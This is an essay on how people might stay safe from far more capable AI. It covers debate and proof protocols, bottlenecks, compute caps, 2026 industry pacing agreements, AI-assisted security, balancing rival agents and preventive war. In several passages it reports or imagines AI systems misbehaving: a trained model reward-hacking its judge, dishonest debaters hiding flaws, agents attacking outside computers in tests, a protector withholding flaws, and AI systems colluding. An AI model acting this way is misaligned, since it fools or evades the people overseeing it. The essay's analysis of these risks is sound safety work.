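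Present AI systems are much weaker provers than the theory assumes. Shu and colleagues tested ten models on 100 true claims, using verifiers that would accept a false claim at most about once in eight million attempts. On the 40 tests that took several rounds, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21. In some of its failures, it found the right method but made a mistake in carrying out the protocol. A verifier who rejects every unproved claim is therefore protected from false claims but also rejects many true ones.

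*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the classical results need a question in exact mathematical form. "Is this contract fair?" has no such form. Theorists can represent the human judgement involved as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. But Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 human judgements all being right, the verifier has to check all 1,000.

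Chen and colleagues avoid this problem for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the judgements are wrong. Suppose a prover would have to falsify more than 1 per cent of the judgements to change the result. Then 500 random checks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one false judgement. The prover also has to show that it asked the oracle the right questions, since true answers to irrelevant questions would pass any spot check.

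### Debate between two strong systems

Another approach is to have a second strong system look for the flaws. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers and keep narrowing the dispute until a human judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that has made a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function gives a wrong result. After a few exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use, and the judge can look that up without understanding the rest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, if a debate can settle a question about n bits of input, the judge needs to inspect only about log n bits of the debate.

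A dishonest debater can hide a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose Alice claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Her opponent Bob can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice then divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each contains no factors. Bob knows that she is lying about at least one interval, but to say which, he would have to factor the number, and that may be too hard for both of them. If he picks an interval at random, he will probably pick one that she told the truth about.

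In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, Bob assigns a probability to each of Alice's sub-claims, and Alice has to find a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither of them knows which, Bob can give each a 1 per cent chance of being false, and Alice then gains almost nothing by challenging him. But an honest Alice can lose if her conclusion depends on every small step being right. She needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the sub-claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had to correct their main theorem because an earlier version defined stability wrongly. Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions.

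*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question. In its protocol, Bob wins at once if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her sub-claims at random and the debate continues on that. In the paper's example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If the majority is actually against her, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so picking one of her supposed supporters at random gives Bob at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of catching her. If she had said that 50 out of 99 papers supported her, a single false one could have reversed the result, so Bob would have objected.

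With a 1/4 chance at every level, a debate five levels deep has at least a 1/4⁵ = 1/1,024 chance of catching a lie. About 4,700 repetitions would raise that to 99 per cent. That is a lot of debates, but if each claim divides into 99 sub-claims, the only obvious alternative is to check about 9.5 billion claims at the lowest level. Li and colleagues also prove that the work required must grow at this rate for any method that treats human judgement as a black box. The protocol avoids the problem with the prime factors because Bob doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false.

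Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two systems of equal ability, with the right incentives, one of which is truthful. If both would gain from the same lie, neither has a reason to expose it. The proofs also define the judge's answers as correct, but real judges make mistakes that a clever debater can exploit.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people and several AI judges. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after the debate. In a comparison called consultancy, a single AI argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it.

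| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but a judge who is right 58 per cent of the time on a two-way choice is still wrong too often to rely on for safety. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, which made the task harder. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but the result still gives little reason to replace human judges with weaker machines.

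Systems can also learn to manipulate the judge instead of answering well. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained AI systems on the verdicts of an AI judge, and a system that faced no critic learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced". When a deliberately weakened judge saw a critique and then a rebuttal, it was nearly as accurate as a normal judge that saw no rebuttal. The critic could still easily sway the judge.

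A correct verdict also settles only the question the judge asked. A stronger agent could honestly prove that two graphs differ while its machines got past the weaker party's physical defences.

### Bottlenecks and distance

If every possible attack needs the same input, cutting off that input stops them all, including those nobody has thought of. During a cholera outbreak in London in 1854, the physician John Snow persuaded local officials to remove the handle of a water pump, although they did not know what caused the disease. The outbreak was already subsiding, but clean water and sewers later kept cholera out of whole countries without anyone having to predict the next strain. In Ashby's table, clean water is a single response that gives the outcome "safe" in nearly every row.

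The defender has to show that every possible attack needs the input, not just every known attack. Some inputs, such as energy, are physically necessary. But an attacker may need to supply very little of the energy itself. For example, an arsonist's match supplies almost none of the heat in a forest fire. A machine without mains electricity may have a battery, or may already have paid someone elsewhere to run a copy of it.

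A bottleneck also has to be narrow, with few suppliers to block. If an opponent can get what it needs from any of 50 suppliers, and the defender has an independent 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The defender often needs the same input too. For example, an owner who turns off the electricity to keep a thief from charging a drone also cuts power to the cold store where the apples are.

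Distance can act as a bottleneck, because an attack has to reach its target. In the standard model of cosmology, the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so nothing that leaves a galaxy more than about 16 billion light years away today can ever reach us, even at the speed of light. If the model is right, we are completely safe from an opponent that far away without any effort on our part, but the opponents we have reason to worry about are likely to be much closer.

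In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how agents with good values could survive alongside "locust-like" ones, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. If war in space favours the defender, whoever reaches a star first can hold it with few resources, and the locusts will have to go elsewhere. Carlsmith said people often tell him they are confident that defenders have this advantage. He was plainly sceptical, though he said he was no expert on the physics. If those people are wrong, everyone else may have to build weapons as fast as the locusts do. An agreement to disarm would not help, because the locusts like building weapons for their own sake.

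A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80 per cent. The main argument is that targets in space are so far apart that attacking them takes a lot of time and resources. An attacker ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and a projectile travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light takes another 10.1 years to arrive. If a ship changed its speed by one metre a second just after the light left it, it would be about 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected when the projectile arrived, and the projectile would miss unless it could steer.

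A planet can't dodge like this. Light from the launch would reach it only about 37 days before the projectile, and every kilogram would hit with the energy of about 130 million tonnes of TNT. Distance therefore protects small, mobile things much better than large, fixed ones. A civilisation that needs big structures to use a star's energy efficiently might have to choose between efficiency and safety.

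A defence that stops others from taking a star may not stop them from destroying it. Another comment on the talk mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a small region of space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. If agents can trigger this, one with very few resources could destroy a star it could not capture, unless somebody policed every place where it might try.

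### Greater numbers and resources

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that a less intelligent party can defeat a smarter one if it has stronger forces. If an opponent a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do played chess with only a king and pawns, he writes, even an unpractised player could beat it by trading piece for piece. In the strategy video game StarCraft, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat such an opponent consistently. He concludes that a lone superintelligence could not conquer the world, because humanity starts with the equivalent of bases all over the map.

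How much extra material a weaker player needs depends on the opponent. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess program Komodo 5–1 in a match where Komodo started every game without a knight. An ordinary chess program chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is a knight down, it rates the losing lines as almost equally bad. Volunteers later trained versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, for handicap games against people. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, which gives a human opponent more chances to make mistakes. By 2025 they were beating grandmasters despite starting a knight down.

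Those games were faster than Smerdon's, and grandmasters do better when they have more time to think. No amount of skill could save a player with only a king and pawns from a competent opponent with a full set of pieces. A large enough lead in material is therefore a durable defence at chess, but a lead that seems sufficient against one program may be too small against a later one.

The engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how numbers could compensate for quality. Let x and y be the sizes of two forces, and a and b the rates at which one soldier in each puts enemies out of action. If everyone can fire at once, then

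dx/dt = −by and dy/dt = −ax

so ax² − by² stays constant throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. A force of 100 facing 1,000 equally matched opponents would be wiped out with few enemy losses. To fight them to a draw, each of the 100 would have to be 100 times as effective as an enemy soldier.

The formula assumes that all 1,000 fight together. If the smaller force can meet them in ten groups of 100, one after another, its soldiers need to be only ten times as effective. An opponent that can intercept orders, jam radios or start quarrels among its enemies may be able to divide them this way, and the defenders then lose most of the benefit of their numbers.

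The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft studied about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side had far greater material power. The stronger side won about 70 per cent of them, but its success declined over time, and after 1950 the weaker side won slightly more than half. When both sides fought in the same way, for example with regular armies in open battle, the weaker side won about a quarter of the wars. When they fought in different ways, for example with guerrillas avoiding battle with a regular army, the weaker side won more than 60 per cent.

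These figures suggest that size alone does not make a party safe. They offer weaker parties only limited encouragement, because both sides in these wars were human and similarly intelligent, and the stronger side could often withdraw. The United States had the means to do far more damage in Vietnam, but it left because Americans decided the war was not worth continuing. Many of these victories therefore depended on the stronger side's motives as well as on the weaker side's defences.

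Microbes as a group have survived every human campaign against them, without any intelligence. If one bacterium in 100 million happens to have a mutation that protects it from a certain drug, a population of a billion will contain about ten resistant ones before anyone takes the first dose. Some of the bacteria can therefore survive a drug they could not have foreseen. But nearly all of them die, and people would not count a defence that saved ten in a billion as a success. Large numbers also don't protect every species of microbe. The smallpox virus could live only in people, and health workers eradicated it by vaccinating those around each new case until it could no longer spread.

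A chess player cannot recruit the opponent's pieces or bring in extra ones. Outside such games, a stronger agent can often gain resources or change the rules. Readers of Hoel's essay point out that Genghis Khan and Alexander nearly conquered the world they knew, though both began as princes. One adds that an agent doesn't need to predict next week's weather if its plan works in any weather. Another expects people to hand over decisions to AI voluntarily, in which case it would never have to fight from a single base. An agent that starts with a millionth of the defenders' resources will overtake them in about 20 years if its resources double every year relative to theirs.

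Changing the rules can help either side. A poor player could beat a chess program by insisting on a wooden board and a physical clock, because the program has no hand to press the clock. Carlsmith observed that a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, so there may be no single scale of strength. This helps the weaker party only if it can keep the contest where it has the advantage, and a more capable opponent will usually have more control over where they meet.

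### Protecting everything at once

Some things can be protected durably. No attacker, however intelligent, can recover a message by studying the encrypted text if the one-time pad was used properly, and a verifier can make the chance of accepting a false proof as small as they like. Adding up small risks is not the main obstacle to extending such protection to everything a person values. If 1,000 things each had a one-in-a-million chance of ever being lost, the chance of losing any of them would be at most one in 1,000.

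But the defender would first have to list them, then find a fact for each that rules out every way of losing it. Nobody has such a fact for health, friendship or political freedom. It's hard even to define exactly what counts as losing a friendship, so no verifier could check a proof that one was safe.

The defences can also interfere with one another. An owner who cuts the orchard off from the world to protect the apples can no longer sell them. Several defences may also depend on the same people. A bribed caretaker could copy the pad, report the verifier's coin tosses and switch the electricity back on. Nobody has shown whether a collection of such defences could keep everything a person values safe for ever.

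## Keeping the capability gap small

A defender who cannot protect everything against a far more capable agent may still be able to stop any agent from becoming that capable. The choice between destruction and accepted vulnerability omits this option. Prevention works best early. A village can refuse permission for a dam upstream much more easily than it can resist a company that already controls the river.

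Ashby's law suggests that the defender can narrow the gap by reducing the variety of the disturbances or increasing the variety of the responses. Stafford Beer called these attenuation and amplification. A head teacher with 1,000 pupils uses both, with a timetable to cut the number of separate requests and a staff of 60 to answer more of them. Attenuation can hide exceptions, such as a pupil the timetable does not suit. Amplification usually takes time or money. For example, a caretaker can send two messages by showing either a red or a white flag, and eight by showing three flags in a row, but that takes three times as long.

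Growth rates matter more than a single comparison. If an opponent gains one bit of variety a year and the defender gains half a bit, the gap widens by 5 bits in ten years. Where Ashby's law applies, the minimum number of outcomes is then 32 times as large. If the opponent gains only three-quarters of a bit a year, the gap takes twenty years to widen by the same amount. Limiting the opponent's pace therefore gives the defender more time, but the gap stops widening only if the defender grows as fast as the opponent or the opponent's variety reaches a limit. In some contests, even a small gap can be too large. In the angel problem, for example, the devil can trap an angel of power 1, but an angel of power 2 can escape.

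### Never creating the stronger agent

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that people should decide not to build artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He says the danger comes from combining all three. A chess program is highly intelligent but can only play chess, and a general system that needs constant human oversight can do many tasks but not on its own. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which means systems that do not combine all three and that people can control in proportion to the systems' power. He expects such tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster science.

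Tools can be more dangerous in combination than individually. Ten tools with eight settings each have 8¹⁰ joint settings, or 30 bits, and a program that chooses among them without supervision is close to a general agent. Aguirre expects people to combine tools while keeping oversight, so his limits would have to apply to the combinations as well as to each tool.

To enforce the limits, he proposes hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI systems. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through the supply chain, and the chips could have built-in security features like those in phones. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. But a cap on computing weakens as methods improve. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability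 every year, then after ten years a fixed cap would permit systems that would have needed 1,024 times as much computing at the start.

### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,200 within days. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but nobody promised to use those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) described their language as careful and slightly vague.

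On 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws published a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urging the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately and to work together until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken progress on capability.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the call on 12 September. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and AI agents at several companies had attacked outside computers without permission during tests. He proposed that each company give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because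 the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he thought that an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. President Trump refused to slow American AI, but his administration set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The White House and several companies also signed a voluntary accord that favours outside evaluation.

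On 30 November, Amodei set out firmer proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he wanted a law to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement. Under his proposals, a company that finished a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later ones, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

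In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) sharply criticises the 14-day wait. He compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 when the driver needs to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that dangerous AI is six generations of models away once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two Amodei hoped for. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during each wait.

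Enforcement is another weakness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but expects that a company's reports could satisfy the law without revealing much. He also complains that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets.

All these measures limit pace, while OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting the gap itself, through "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI suggests measuring progress mainly by *perplexity*, alongside other tests. Perplexity is 2ᴴ, where H is the average number of bits of surprise in each piece of text when a model predicts it, so better models have lower scores. A model with 3 bits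 of surprise has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations.

Perplexity is hard to fake if the test text is secret, and using it does not require anyone to list what a model might do. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and a defender cares about the model's effects. A model's perplexity stays the same when it is given a bank account and run as a thousand copies. A limit based on perplexity would therefore need separate limits on what models can access and how many of them run at once.

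### Why rivals find limits hard to keep

Companies may all prefer a slower race and still keep racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does. The first number in each cell below is company A's payoff, and the second is B's.

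| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

Agreements are easier to keep if the companies meet this choice again and again. Suppose they choose once a month, there is a probability δ that the contest continues for another month, and each company will race for ever once it catches the other cheating. If cheating stays hidden for m months, the cheat gets 4 in each of those months and 1 in every later month. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

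3 ≥ 4(1 − δᵐ) + δᵐ, or δᵐ ≥ 1/3

With δ = 0.9, the agreement holds if inspectors detect cheating within ten months. If the reward for racing alone rises from 4 to 5, the condition becomes δᵐ ≥ 1/2, and they must detect it within six months. Embedded evaluators could make the detection time, m, much shorter. They are also supposed to end the uncertainty OpenAI complains about, that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

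The model no longer applies if racing for a few months gives one side a permanent lead, because the other side can't punish it afterward. Aguirre thinks fear of a rival gaining such a lead drives governments as well as companies. The companies also hope to capture a significant share of the world's annual output, which he puts at 100 trillion dollars, by automating human work. Each competitor believes it would use the power better than the others would.

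Agreements between companies may need government support for legal reasons, as Amodei acknowledges. Agreements between countries also need trust. China has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A government that gave up on agreement might consider sabotaging a rival's projects, but that would not avoid conflict.

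### Becoming more capable

People could also try to keep up with AI by enhancing their own abilities. OpenAI's proposed limits would rise with human abilities, so drugs, implants or genetic changes that improved people's thinking would let AI advance further without widening the gap. But if AI systems doubled their range of effects every year, a treatment that made people ten times as capable overnight would offset only about 3.3 years of growth (log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3). Genetic changes to embryos would take about 25 years to produce adults, and by then the systems' range of effects would have doubled 25 times, growing by a factor of more than 33 million. Enhancement could help for long only if it kept improving at a similar rate or if somebody also capped AI capabilities.

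It would also create a new capability gap. The first people to become ten times as capable could threaten everyone else, who would have the same reasons to worry about them as about a machine. Offering the treatment to everybody would reduce this danger, but the first recipients would still have a head start.

Institutions can amplify human abilities without changing anyone's brain. A regulator with 1,000 inspectors can examine far more than one person can, but it is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. He notes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

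Instead of debating every new model, a legislature can pass one law that lets an agency immediately halt training or extend a waiting period. Amodei's proposals would allow this. But someone still has to notice when to use the law, and the agency can be lobbied or deceived. An opponent that can corrupt the inspectors' information may avoid a halt or delay even while the law remains in force.

### Borrowing strength in computer security

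The weaker party's quickest way to become more capable may be to use the same kind of tools as its opponent. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. No form of education or drug has had a comparable effect on programmers. But if the same people have to check all the code in the same number of hours, each line gets an eighth as much attention as before.

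Computer security is the best test so far of borrowed strength, because attackers and defenders can use the same models. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that models' hacking ability was improving faster than the earlier trend. In September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives defenders early access to its models so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar access.

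*AI Safety Paradox* argues that defenders will eventually win this contest. It assumes that a system has a large but finite number of flaws and that fixing each one costs c, most of which pays for intelligence. A defender with a budget B can fix B/c flaws. As intelligence gets cheaper, c falls towards zero, and the defender can eventually afford to fix every flaw.

Suppose a network has 50,000 flaws, the defender has £1,000,000 and an attacker has £10,000. At £1,000 a flaw, the defender can fix 1,000 and the attacker can try ten. If the price falls to £20 a flaw, the defender can fix all 50,000, leaving the attacker none to exploit.

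Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last flaws. At £20.20 a flaw, the defender can fix about 49,500, or 99 per cent. But the attacker can now try 495 at random, and the chance that all of them have been fixed is only 0.99⁴⁹⁵, or 0.7 per cent. Cheaper intelligence helps both sides, and the attacker keeps winning until the defender has fixed almost every flaw. A defender who stops just short of that point has spent nearly the whole budget for very little protection, unless the fixes concentrated on the flaws that attackers find first.

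The argument also holds only if the number of flaws stays finite as engineers add new software, and the cost of fixing flaws falls along with the cost of finding them. *AI Safety Paradox* acknowledges that it fails if there are infinitely many ways to attack, or if attackers can cut their costs much further than defenders can. Its extension to biology looks weaker. The paper uses an AI search tool's estimate that about 40,000 kinds of virus could viably attack the human body, and imagines a superintelligence preparing a countermeasure for each mutation in advance. A superintelligence might design 40,000 vaccines cheaply, but people would still have to test, make and inject them.

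Early access helps only if owners install the fixes in time. If a tenth of owners never install a fix, their machines stay vulnerable, and attackers can study the published fix to find the flaw. Restrictions on powerful models can also take them away from defenders. As Fortune reported, Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

Counting repairs does not show how many flaws remain. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, Diario TI reports, which could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. A method biologists use to count fish can help estimate the total. Suppose one team finds 600 flaws and a second team, working separately, finds 500, of which 300 are already on the first team's list. The first team found three-fifths of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about three-fifths of all the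 flaws. That puts the total at about 1,000. The two teams found 800 between them, so about 200 are still unknown.

The calculation fails if both teams use the same AI model and overlook the same things. They might then have 450 flaws in common, and the estimated total would fall to 667, with only 17 unknown, but the network would be no safer. An attacker with a different model could find flaws that neither team could have found, so defenders have good reason to use several unrelated models even if one is clearly the best.

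### The protector as a stronger agent

A tool that finds flaws does not have to be trustworthy in every respect, because an engineer can confirm each flaw it reports by reproducing the attack. But the engineer cannot confirm that the tool reported every flaw it found, since a tool that found 100 flaws and withheld one would look the same as a tool that found 99.

This difficulty grows as the protector becomes more capable. Protection against an agent with far more variety than people may require another such agent, and people would then be vulnerable to the protector for the same reasons they needed it. Trusting it to be benevolent would be a form of accepted vulnerability. People could limit it to checking software inside a sealed computer, but a protector that has to stop attacks as they happen needs access to the systems under attack.

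The AI researcher Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control with the help of AI monitoring, while aligned systems remain far enough ahead of misaligned ones to prevent them from endangering the world. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi praises this account but notes that it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Without a cap, the aligned systems have to keep getting stronger, so the gap between people and the systems that protect them widens.

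People might close that gap in steps, by checking a system slightly more capable than themselves, using it to check a slightly more capable one, and so on. If each of 20 steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of working, the whole chain would have about an 82 per cent chance. Each further advance would add a step and lower that chance.

Competition also pushes people to supervise their protectors less. thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that trading with "the future of the machine world" has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades. He thinks organisations converge on giving more of themselves to it, whatever they set out to do.

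### Balancing strong agents against one another

If no single protector is safe, people might rely on several that restrain one another. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues propose using competing AI systems this way in *Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI as a Contingent Solution*. If the agents are independent and have unrelated goals, the probability that they all become harmful falls exponentially as their number rises.

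Suppose each agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of being harmful.

| Agents | At least one harmful | Most harmful | All harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% | 0.0000001% |

If one good agent can restrain any number of harmful ones, adding agents makes people much safer. Adding agents also helps, though less, if a majority of good agents is enough to restrain the rest. But if a single harmful agent can do irreparable damage before the others react, each added agent makes people less safe. How well a balance among agents protects people therefore depends on whether attack or defence is easier, and computer security suggests that attack can stay easier for a long time.

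The agents' independence is also doubtful, because companies train their models on similar data by similar methods. If there is a 2 per cent chance that all the agents share a hidden, harmful fault, adding more agents cannot bring the chance that all of them are harmful below 2 per cent. The models can also influence one another, and an agent is a poor check on a rival that can persuade it. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues designed debates in which "red agents" intervened to change the other models' opinions.

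A weaker party can tip the balance between stronger ones only while they are nearly equal. Suppose two agents have strengths of 100 and 99, and people have a strength of 2. People can give the weaker agent a lead of 101 to 100 by joining it, so both agents have a reason to treat them well. If the agents become a thousand times stronger and people do not, the gap between the agents grows to 1,000, and people are too weak to change which one is ahead.

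The rivals might also prefer a deal to a fight. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another in the 18th century, yet between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves, partly to preserve the balance between them, since each wanted compensation for the others' gains. Belgium did better after the great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839, and kept its independence until Germany invaded 75 years later.

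Collusion between AI systems would face the same obstacle as an agreement between AI companies, because each party could gain by betraying the others. People could encourage betrayal by rewarding any system that exposed a plot, keeping the systems from communicating and preventing them from checking whether a partner had kept the agreement. In the formula for the two companies, cooperation lasts only if cheating is detected quickly, so people would want the detection delay m to be short for the companies and long for the AI systems. But far more capable agents would probably be better than people at detecting betrayal. Copies of the same model might not need to communicate, since each could predict the others' choices from its own.

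## Destroying the stronger agent early

Limits on growth can fail or come too late. A defender may then consider attacking while it is still the stronger side. *Preventive destruction* means destroying or disabling an agent because of what it could do later, before any attack is under way. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, tries to stop an assault that the other side is about to launch. Villagers who blow up a half-built dam are acting preventively. The company upstream has not harmed them and may not intend to, but once the reservoir is full, they will be subject to the company's decisions.

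### Why a rising party cannot promise restraint

War destroys things that both sides want. If they agree on how likely each is to win, they should be able to divide the prize accordingly and avoid the destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the *commitment problem*, which arises when a side cannot bind itself to keep an agreement that both would prefer to war. A side that is growing stronger can promise restraint, but it will later be able to demand more, and no court or police force will make it keep its promise. The declining side can foresee this and may attack while its chances are still good.

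Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and the winner of a war takes every prize from then on. Fighting this year would reduce the declining side's payoff by 0.2. Fighting next year would reduce it by only 0.1, but that side's chance of winning would have fallen to 20%.

Next year, a war would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the declining side, so the rising side will offer it no more than that. To keep the peace, the rising side can at most give up all of this year's prize as well, which makes its best offer worth 1.1. A war this year is worth 2p − 0.2 to the declining side, where p is its present chance of winning. This exceeds the best offer when p is above 0.65, and then no deal exists. For example, war is worth 1.0 if p is 0.6, which leaves room for a deal, but 1.4 if p is 0.8, which does not.

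Even when p is 0.8, there is a division that both sides would prefer to war. The declining side could take 1 this year and 0.5 next year, a total of 1.5, which is more than the 1.4 it would expect from war. The rising side would keep 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 it would expect from war before its own costs. But next year the rising side can hand over 0.1 instead of 0.5. Nobody would believe a threat by the declining side to fight for the rest, because war would by then be worth only 0.1 to it.

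Neither side in this example is mistaken or unusually greedy. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there whatever it had promised. The historian A. J. P. Taylor wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". But German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, so Fearon thinks the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it alone.

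Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition for this kind of breakdown. The *bargaining surplus* is whatever remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could secure by force. Peace fails if power shifts by more than the surplus from one period to the next. In one version of his model, fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rising side's chance of winning increases by Δ. If both sides care enough about the future, war follows when

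Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize, a jump of more than 25 percentage points rules out peace. The same rise spread over many periods might never rule it out, so a defender has another reason to prefer a slower rise.

Powell also describes a motive for war that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring an opponent costs money every year, whereas eliminating it might cost a large sum once. If guards cost £10,000 a year and removing the threat would cost £100,000, the guards would cost more after ten years. A party can therefore have a financial reason to attack even when its defence works perfectly.

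### When the agent's motives are unknown

Fearon's two sides understand each other's motives, but a defender facing a new kind of agent has to guess its motives. In a simple example, life without the agent is worth 0, ruin is worth −100 and life with a benign agent is worth +20. In this example, a hostile agent would bring ruin, and so would a failed attack on either kind of agent. If the agent has a 30 per cent chance of being hostile, accepting it has an expected value of 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 20 = −16. An attack that succeeds with probability s has an expected value of −100(1 − s), so attacking is better only if s is above 84 per cent.

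| Chance that the agent is hostile | Value of accepting it | Chance of success needed to justify an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +8 | none is high enough |
| 20% | −4 | 96% |
| 30% | −16 | 84% |
| 50% | −40 | 60% |
| 90% | −88 | 12% |

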